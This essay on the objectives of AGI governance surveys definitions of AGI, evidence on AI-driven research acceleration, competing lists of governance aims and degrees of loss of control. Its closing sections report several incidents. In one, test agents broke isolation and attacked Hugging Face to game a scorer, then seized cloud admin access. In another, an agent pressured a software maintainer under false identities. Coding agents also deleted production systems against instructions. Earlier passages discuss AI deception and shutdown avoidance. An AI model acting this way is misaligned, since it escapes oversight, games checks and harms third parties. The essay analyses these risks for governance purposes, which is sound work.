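# The objectives of AGI governance and how to rank their urgency

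## AGI, governance, and what counts as an objective

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and some people think such systems already exist. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI governance covers the laws, norms, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. Dafoe also uses the term in a normative sense in *AI Governance*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook. In this sense, it is the aspiration that these rules and institutions promote good decisions, by which he means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones.

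It is still an open question what AGI governance should make good decisions about, and for whom. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the futures-research network's study, in which 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and guidelines. It also notes that states have not agreed on an international framework for AGI, as they have for nuclear energy and civil aviation. The people who might write one want different things from it. The network's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) gathered the views of 55 experts and public figures on 22 questions, including how to keep power from centralising, how to keep AGI away from terrorists, how to stop an arms race from ending in war, and whether AGIs should have rights. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wanted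 a global conversation about distributing the benefits and access fairly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worried that superhuman AI might arrive before anyone had built guardrails against catastrophe. A rule that addresses one of these concerns may do nothing about the other.

### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Whether Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition used.

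OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra probably doesn't meet that definition. According to OpenAI figures listed by the AGI Society, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on the AutomationBench benchmark. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including a later version of Astra, on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One institute's office work is a small sample, but the charter's definition covers most of the economy, including much work that isn't done at a computer.

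Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask instead whether an AI can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, reading and working memory, weight each at 10%, and treat a total of 100% as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information. A system with a zero in that domain cannot score above 90%, so Astra's standing under this definition depends heavily on whether it can form lasting memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because great strength in one domain can hide the complete absence of another. The score also has a narrower purpose than the charter's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues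 say that it does not directly predict automation, so a system could score 100% and still do a job poorly.

The Millennium Project has a third definition: a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, with strategies similar to or better than those of humans. Astra does well on novel problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment, learn how it behaves, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to run any developer's model, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. The test doesn't measure whether Astra can edit its own code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, describes people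 as still central to AI development.

Under another definition, Astra is AGI, and so were its predecessors of 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but, in his view, general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

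This is a practical problem for anyone drafting a law. A statute that banned deploying AGI without a licence would have covered the chatbots of 2023 under Agüera y Arcas's definition, but might cover nothing yet on sale under the charter's. A better test is unlikely to end the argument soon. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doubts that there will ever be a single test, given what the word "general" implies.

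Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Caporal reports that Meta's annual report, filed in January 2026, defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence. The Millennium Project defines it as AGI that has become independent of people and develops its own purposes without their understanding, awareness or control. A superintelligence could do as its makers ask under Meta's definition, but by definition could not under the Millennium Project's, which makes preventing superintelligence much the same as preventing loss of control. Two people who agree on every fact and value can therefore still disagree about a ban on superintelligence. On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk announced that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, without saying which model he meant. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, replied that nobody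 yet had a car able to drive itself in all conditions.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most consequential recent evidence concerns AI's role in building better AI. In November the evaluation nonprofit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes its main conclusions. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of this acceleration, with significant uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

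Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also offer a rival explanation. Their analysis, cited in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that one such input, the computing power used for training, did not grow fast enough to explain it.

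OpenAI's figures are also internal but more detailed. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

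How high these numbers look depends on how much failure one accepts. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. Projections from standard benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He concludes that the famous charts of AI progress badly mislead people about real work, and that the gap is widening.

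Forecasters who start from the benchmarks reach a different conclusion. In a post that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Much of the disagreement is about whether progress on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as coding and mathematics, carries over to tasks that need judgement. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes both kinds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations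 useful. That result favours Naam for now, but it is a weak basis for assuming that there is plenty of time, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The dispute mostly affects how soon governance has to work. What governance should achieve is a separate question that needs its own distinctions.

### Objectives and instruments

Suppose a legislature requires every AGI to have an off-switch. The switch is an instrument, something people build or enact to bring about a state of affairs. That state of affairs is the objective. Here, the objective is presumably that people can correct or stop an AI system that goes wrong.

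One way to tell an objective from an instrument is to ask whether legislators would accept another way of getting the same result. If engineers found a way to make systems accept correction reliably, legislators could repeal the requirement for a switch and lose nothing. A second test is to imagine the instrument in place without the objective being met. Every system might have a switch, but hospitals and the power grid could depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares to press it, or copies of the system could be running on machines that the switch does not reach.

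Real proposals often mix instruments with objectives. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Publishing these indicators is an instrument for achieving the company's stated objectives of informed public discussion and continued human oversight. Scoring "public reporting" 7 and "human oversight" 9 on the same list would therefore compare an instrument with one of the objectives it serves.

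An instrument can also help with one objective and harm another. If a single ministry holds the off-switch for every AGI in a country, people can stop the systems, but the ministry gains power over everyone who relies on them. How good the switch is overall depends on how much the ability to correct AGI matters compared with the danger of concentrated power. Ranking the instruments therefore requires at least a rough ranking of the objectives.

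People can want an objective as a means to something else, as an end in itself, or as both. They usually want to be able to correct AI because uncorrected errors might kill people or destroy livelihoods. If that is the only reason, the ability to correct AI is worth only as much as the harm it averts. Some people also want it for its own sake. The difference would show if nobody could correct an AI, but it never erred and everyone was as healthy and rich as they would have been with a correctable one. Someone who sees nothing wrong with this values correction only as a means, while someone who objects that humanity no longer governs itself also values it as an end. Evidence about AI won't settle their disagreement, because they agree about every consequence. The distinction still affects how objectives are ranked, because crediting the same saved lives to both "people survive" and "people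 can correct AI" counts those lives twice.

The last distinction is between goals to maximise and limits not to cross. Suppose that in trials, operators manage to stop system A 999 times in 1,000 and system B 990 times, but B is expected to produce far more medical discoveries. A government that treats the ability to stop a system as one goal among several can weigh B's nine extra failures per thousand against the discoveries, and may choose B. A government that requires at least 995 successful stops per 1,000 must reject B, whatever discoveries it might produce. If the minimum were 985, both systems would pass, and the limit alone would give no reason to prefer A.

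So a limit sets a firm minimum level of protection but gives no reason to improve on it. Somebody also has to choose the number. No finite set of trials can show that a switch will always work, so a government that demanded proof that it never fails would in effect ban the technology. Many objectives in AGI governance can take either form, and people who seem to disagree about an objective's importance sometimes disagree only about which form it should take.

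### The candidate objectives

Dafoe sorts the extreme risks of AI into four clusters: inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; war between great powers; failures to control AI systems or to give them the goals their makers intend; and the erosion of values under competition. He observes that analysts tend to focus more on risks than on opportunities. If we restate his clusters as conditions worth bringing about and add the opportunities, they suggest six candidate objectives.

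- Preventing loss of control means that AI systems do not act against the intentions of those responsible for them in ways that these people cannot readily correct or stop.
- Keeping development safe means that developers find and repair dangerous faults in time, guard their systems against misuse, and do not cut this work short for fear of a rival.
- Avoiding concentration of power means that no small group of people, firms, states or AI systems gains power that others can no longer check.
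- Keeping the peace means that AI does not bring about a war between states, whether by rewarding the side that strikes first or by escalating a crisis faster than leaders can follow.
- Sharing benefits means that the wealth, health and knowledge that AGI makes possible reach people generally, including those whose work it replaces.
- Keeping the future open means that later generations can still change the arrangements that people make now.

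## How lists of objectives are drawn up, and whether AGI needs its own

Dafoe's four clusters start from things that could go wrong. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, draw up objectives more systematically, starting from what would be unusual about the technology itself. They call this a "vector field" approach.

### The vector field method

Socialists and libertarians want different things from government, and probably will from AI governance too. One way to draw up a list of objectives despite such disagreements is to argue that a particular ethical theory is right and work out what follows from it. Bostrom and colleagues instead ask how people of many political views should change their priorities if superintelligence were on its way.

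They assume, without arguing for it, that some time this century cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and that early versions might quickly build better ones. They then look for challenges and opportunities that would be unique to that world or unusually large in it. For each one, they ask which qualities of a policy would matter more than they do now, by the standards of many different people. They call the answers desiderata. Most of these are objectives in the sense used so far, although some describe a good way of making decisions rather than a good outcome.

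Let X be the weight that someone gives to an objective today, and Y the special circumstances. Then f_Y(X) is the weight that the same person should give to it in those circumstances. In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed amount. Suppose one voter gives economic equality a weight of 2 and another gives it 8, and superintelligence is a reason to add 1. Their new weights are 3 and 9. They still disagree about equality just as much, but they agree that its weight should rise. The function works like a vector field in mathematics, which attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows the direction in which superintelligence should shift that position.

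The function can also be more complicated. For example, people might need to think about equality differently because some kinds of inequality would stop mattering and others would start to. But superintelligence has to change different ideologies in related ways. If it pushed each one in an unrelated direction, the function would only list a separate result for each ideology, and the paper would have to go back to defending one theory or working through them all. The paper also excludes shared changes that nobody would welcome. Superintelligence might give two states more reason to attack each other, but neither would want a general policy of attacking each other more.

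The method doesn't produce a ranking. Suppose both voters now give safety a weight of 5, and superintelligence is a reason to add 3, which brings both to 8. The voter who cares little about equality puts safety first, by 8 to 3, while the egalitarian still puts equality first, by 9 to 8. A single ranking requires deciding how much each weight should change and also what weights people should start with, which is the political argument the method was meant to avoid.

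### Four groups of objectives

Bostrom and colleagues sort their desiderata under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

Efficiency concerns how much value is produced in total. Superintelligence might let the economy produce far more, and soon, so wasting the chance would be a greater loss than usual. One objective is therefore progress that leads to safe superintelligence and reaches people in good time. Another is AI safety, because the same technology might destroy humanity. Superintelligence might also make some means of mass destruction cheap, or set off a race in which developers neglect precautions. The paper therefore calls for "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic measures in time if catastrophe would otherwise follow. It also includes avoiding turbulence, because rapid change could break agreements and outpace legislators.

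Allocation concerns who benefits from superintelligence. Superintelligence would expose everyone to risk, and it could shift wealth and power abruptly or concentrate them in a few hands. Nobody yet knows who would come out ahead. There might also be so much wealth that a tiny fraction of it could do a great deal of good. The paper infers that everybody should get some benefit, that the transition should keep enough continuity for people to rely on their institutions, and that the future should show "epsilon-magnanimity", epsilon being the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. A very rich society could satisfy many causes that people oppose only because of their cost, so how generous the rich are matters less than whether they are generous at all.

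The population group has no counterpart in Dafoe's clusters. Its objectives are rules against mistreating digital minds and coordinated decisions about creating them, because these minds might be able to suffer and people could copy them cheaply and in vast numbers. If a democracy gave each copy a vote, anyone with enough money could gain votes by making copies. A democracy would therefore have to restrict copying, deny some persons an equal vote, or let people buy influence this way.

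Process is about how people decide. Policymakers would face unfamiliar and highly technical problems, events might outpace treaties, and some familiar principles might stop working. For example, a deal is usually acceptable if both sides consent to it, but consent is a poor test if one side has an AI that can persuade almost anyone to agree to almost anything. The paper therefore calls for decision-makers who understand the technology, institutions that can either act quickly or slow development down, and rules that can adapt.

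One such argument goes from shared risk to shared benefit. Superintelligence would endanger everybody, including people who had no say in building it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. By ordinary standards of fairness, people who impose a risk on others should compensate them. Compensation often comes after an accident, but after human extinction nobody would be left to give or receive it. Everyone who bore the risk should therefore get a share of the gains if things go well.

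This argument is weaker for someone who thinks the risk is negligible, and the paper acknowledges that it applies only to people who give fairness some weight. It also doesn't settle how large the girl's share should be. Giving her a share doesn't mean she has consented to the risk, since she might prefer that nobody ran it.

Self-interest is a separate argument for the same objective. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so people who don't know whether they will win or lose from superintelligence benefit from agreeing to insure one another. This argument weakens as the winners become easier to predict, and the leading AI companies probably have less reason to agree to such insurance now than they had in 2018. If so, an agreement to share gains becomes harder to reach the longer people wait.

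The authors do not claim their list is complete, and some of its objectives can conflict. For example, conditional stabilisation might require a single global authority or intensive surveillance, while continuity is partly meant to keep power from becoming needlessly concentrated.

### What recent documents say governance is for

More recent lists have come from committees and coalitions. In 2024 the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, made up of the Assembly's former presidents, called for a panel of experts on AGI because other international bodies had mostly dealt with narrower AI. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project chaired the panel, whose nine members included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They served in a personal capacity, so their report does not bind any government. The report went formally to the President of the General Assembly, according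 to the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

*Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on dw2, the futurist David Wood's blog, quotes the panel's report at length. The panel names six outcomes to prevent and says the purpose of UN governance is to align AGI with "global human values, security, and development". The panel may well be right that AGI is urgent, but its conclusion is poor evidence of that because the Council had instructed it to "stress the urgency of addressing AGI issues".

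The other long document is Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 and has 33 principles under five headings. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) describes a coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. In late November, the declaration's website listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories, including Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. They agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, which makes it easier for such different people to sign but harder to tell which principles any one of them would defend. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, endorsed the spirit in a separate statement and added that work is essential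 to human dignity and must be central to the debate.

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a globally inclusive framework within a year to manage AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He also warned that humanity needs international oversight to retain control of the technology.

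| | UN expert panel on AGI (2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Guterres's call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AGI, as distinct from narrower AI | All AI, with stricter rules for superintelligence and highly autonomous systems | AI in general |
| Main purpose | AGI that fits human values, security and development | Controllable tools that serve people and strengthen their abilities | Human control of AI |
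| Harms to prevent | Irreversible loss of oversight; weapons of mass destruction; attacks on infrastructure; concentrated power, inequality and conflict; existential harm; loss of AGI's benefits | Loss of control; concentrated power; harm to children, families and communities; loss of liberty and privacy; companies that escape responsibility | AI risks that countries should manage together |
| Main instruments | Observatory, certification system, framework convention, feasibility study for a UN agency | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it; off-switches; testing; legal liability | Risk framework within a year, with international oversight |

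Human control is the only objective they all share. The panel and the declaration's signatories also agree that power should not become too concentrated and that people should share AI's benefits widely. Only the panel lists wars over AGI and weapons that terrorists might build with its help, and only the panel treats the loss of future benefits as a catastrophe in its own right. The declaration has principles on childhood, family life and addiction to chatbots, which the others lack, and Guterres is the only one to set a deadline.

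Bostrom and colleagues want to protect any digital minds that can suffer, whereas the declaration rules out legal personhood for AI and says developers should not design systems that deserve it. These positions are compatible if developers can tell which designs would deserve personhood and avoid them. If developers build such a system by accident, Bostrom and colleagues would want to protect it, while the declaration would still deny it legal personhood.

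The number of lists that contain an objective is a poor measure of its importance, partly because authors group objectives differently. The panel puts concentrated power, unemployment, propaganda and war under one outcome but divides forms of lost control between two. The declaration puts shared prosperity and the danger of locking in a social order under the heading of concentrated power. It also lists off-switches, which are instruments, alongside the principle that humanity must remain in control.

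The lists are also less independent than they look. Bengio sat on the AGI panel and signed the declaration. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a slide presentation to the Council of Presidents, Glenn (2026) mentions that another panellist, José Jaime Villalobos, leads the Future of Life Institute's work on a draft UN treaty. Some of the agreement between the panel and the declaration therefore comes from the same people holding the same views in both places.

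A committee with different members can produce a different list. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from Glenn's panel. Glenn quotes him regretting that the scientific panel has no working group on AGI. Bengio says its members worry much more about present harms, concentrated power, inequality and human rights, and that some resisted discussing loss of control as a plausible result of AI deception. He says those who resisted included ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry. UN News' *The science is here* (2026) lists the seven domains covered in the scientific panel's first assessment, published in July 2026. They range from economic implications to child safety, and none is specific to AGI.

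### The case for a list of its own

The AGI panel argues for treating AGI separately because humans may be unable to restore reliable oversight if AGI systems improve themselves and people connect them to infrastructure. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, and they could not do so if an accident ended human oversight for good. The Millennium Project adds that one actor's AGI could affect everyone, for example through its effects on financial stability and nuclear deterrence.

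The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* cites the Cold War as a precedent. Many people then thought nuclear war was inevitable, yet shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements to manage it. The analogy supports the hope that rivals can agree, but inspectors could count missiles, whereas there is no agreement on what qualifies as an AGI. Even the panel's own papers differ. The mandate describes an AI that can edit its own code, while the report, UNCPGA (2025), defines AGI as systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks.

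Some of the panel's six outcomes don't depend on AGI. A specialised system could help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and a company could gain a dangerous monopoly with AI that doesn't meet any definition of AGI. The case for a separate list is therefore strongest for the outcomes in which AI acts on its own, and critics have concentrated on those.

### Mueller's three fallacies

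Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, considers AGI an unscientific myth. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The argument dates from a paper he released in 2024, and the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) lists three fallacies that he finds behind fears of extinction. The first is that a machine can have general intelligence. The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human-like goals, desires and an urge to survive. The third is that superior powers of calculation would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world and society.

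The evidence from 2026 on general intelligence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra can explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to aim for, which no calculator or chess program can do. Yet OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models to users. That looks more like a broad collection of uneven skills than a single quantity called intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* also warns policymakers that AGI is a contested term and that the supposed consensus around it is an illusion.

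Mueller has a good argument against writing the word "AGI" into a statute, but legislators can write rules without it. Glenn's slides include a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut a system down once it could improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Engineers could test for each of these abilities, whatever they think of general intelligence. The proposal is weak because it would require all four before a shutdown. Glenn warns that an unregulated system able to rewrite its own code might be impossible to turn off. If so, a rule that applies only after a system gains that ability would come too late.

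Mueller's criticism that the panel's language is anthropomorphic has some merit. The panel writes in one place that AI systems already show self-preservation "behavior", and in another that people have observed self-preservation "goals". Researchers can observe behaviour, but they have to infer goals from it. A model that deceives its testers might have a stable aim, or it might be imitating a story in its training data.

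The danger does not require human-like desires, however. Suppose engineers train a system to finish long tasks and reward it only when it finishes. It cannot finish if someone switches it off, so training may favour behaviour that prevents a shutdown, even if the system feels nothing about its own survival. Glenn's slides cite documented deceptive strategies in five models from several companies. In a statement published by the United Nations on the scientific panel's 2026 report, Bengio refers to growing evidence of deception and says that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A person can accept that this guarantee is missing without believing that machines want anything. Deception in a test is still much less than a sustained attempt to escape control, though.

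Mueller's strongest argument is that calculation does not bring unlimited power. A system that can design a factory still needs land, machinery and permission to build it. But a system with limited power could still do irreversible damage if it had enough access, which people may provide for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI's researchers already delegate parts of their own work to agents. The panel's warning about AI "integrated with infrastructures" is about delegation, which could be dangerous even if Mueller is right about everything else.

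Even if all of Mueller's objections succeeded, most of the candidate objectives would remain. A government can worry about misuse, monopoly, war and unemployment without believing that a machine could have general intelligence or goals of its own. The objections would rule out the kind of loss of control in which AI pursues its own aims, but people could still lose control of a system through error or dependence.

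### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University have a different objection. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Before a new method has much effect, companies have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. This takes especially long where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they expect much human work to consist of supervising AI.

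Narayanan and Kapoor also think that policies designed for superintelligence could do harm. If governments restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers, those developers gain power, and a single failure can affect everyone who depends on them. Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They favour measures such as better defences against cyberattacks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

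Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits Hong's and Naam's findings that AI still struggles with real work, but AI research may be an exception. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on a new system, while an AI company can give one to its engineers the day it works. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether AI explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, as METR says, or spending does, as Imas and Garicano say. If METR is right, adoption may be quick in the one industry where it could speed up everything else. If Imas and Garicano are right, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

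A deeper disagreement is about whether society can recover. Resilience works very well against harms that leave people able to learn and rebuild, such as fraud, most cyberattacks and lost jobs. It offers much less against extinction or a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such catastrophes as speculative and object to drastic policies based on them. Bostrom and colleagues partly meet this objection by limiting stabilisation to cases where a catastrophe would otherwise occur. But somebody would have to identify those cases, and a government that wanted sweeping powers would have a strong incentive to claim that it faced one.

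Resilience is also a means to several of the candidate objectives at once, rather than an alternative to them. People want hospitals to survive a cyberattack, for example, because they want patients to live. A legislature that funds resilience generously still has to decide how much to spend on preventing harms from which nobody could recover.

Most of a list for AGI would therefore look like a list for any powerful AI, with some of the weights changed. This roughly follows the vector field method. Loss of control has the strongest case for separate treatment, because it becomes more likely as systems depend less on people, and because society might not get a second chance. That case depends on how AI systems behave and what people let them do, so legislators can act on it without first defining AGI.

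## Preventing loss of control

Loss of control requires both that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they cannot readily correct or stop it. A chatbot that ignores an instruction does not meet the second condition, because its user can close the window. A system that nobody could stop but that always did what the people responsible for it wanted would not meet the first, though they would still be taking a serious risk. The word "readily" is vague, because stopping a system could mean pulling a plug or rebuilding a country's power grid.

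### Three degrees of loss

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe it must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. A literal reading of the Code covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Safety Report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple.

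To find out what researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sort such events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three degrees:

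- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national event. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight were bounded losses and four were strict. The least damaging would cost about $30 billion, so Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation is not really what researchers mean by loss of control.

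The three degrees are a good guide to damage, but persistence needs a separate judgement, because Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore cannot show an event that does little economic damage but is permanent. Suppose AI systems came to run every government and nobody could remove them, but everyone stayed healthy and prosperous. The economic damage might be zero, even though the change would be permanent. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but it is central to many people's worries about loss of control.

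### What people would be losing

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. The last condition excludes events like the sunrise, which happens reliably without anyone controlling it.

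They think preventing loss of control requires four things. In a city that uses AI to run its water supply, for example, officials must be able to choose their targets for water quality and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so that they find out when the water is bad and can act. They need enough capacity to cope with disruptions such as a drought or a burst main. Finally, the parts of the system must have compatible goals, so that the pumping software doesn't save electricity by letting the pressure drop. Each of these can fail while the others still work. For instance, officials may have an off-switch but not know to use it because their sensors report clean water when it is dirty.

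On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In one of the paper's examples, a court receives so much AI-generated fake evidence that it can no longer do its job. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long existed. Their definition is too broad for ranking objectives. Almost any harm from AI stops somebody from achieving their goals, so preventing loss of control would include most of the other objectives. But they are right that control comes in degrees and that we have to ask who has it and over what. For example, a company can lose control of one agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) but keep control of its business, and a government can lose control of an industry while every company in it still controls its products.

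### Misuse, malfunction and delegation

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person directs the harm. American agencies made this distinction in voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes the guidance, a "control incident" is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an adversary told it to. The two problems need different remedies. Checking customers' identities may keep a criminal away from a powerful model, but it does not stop an agent from overstepping while it works for a legitimate customer.

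Malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control because it can cause it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour service outage. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong objective, from pure malfunction, and treat both as possible triggers of loss of control. A malfunction is ordinary if engineers can notice and fix it, but the same malfunction would be a loss of control if it locked them out of a power grid.

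People can also hand over decisions willingly. A minister who lets an AI system set interest rates keeps control if she can take the decision back next month and still has staff who know how to make it. The International AI Safety Report uses the term "passive" loss of control for cases where people delegate decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex to oversee. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and found that this can happen gradually. As agents prove useful, operators check the agents' work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and end up transferring authority they never meant to give.

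### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A flaw in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway.

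Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Stuart Russell had this in mind when he spoke of "significant loss of control events" (reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*).

By the standard of Stix and colleagues, the attack was probably a deviation. The investigators describe compromised systems, data and credentials, but nothing that suggests $1.4 billion in damage. In its persistence, the attack comes closer to a bounded loss. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's servers. But one of the investigators notes in a shorter post with the same title as METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026),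 that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after the period they studied ended on 13 July. The full extent of the breach was outside their remit, so the classification is provisional.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm, so this was clearly a deviation.

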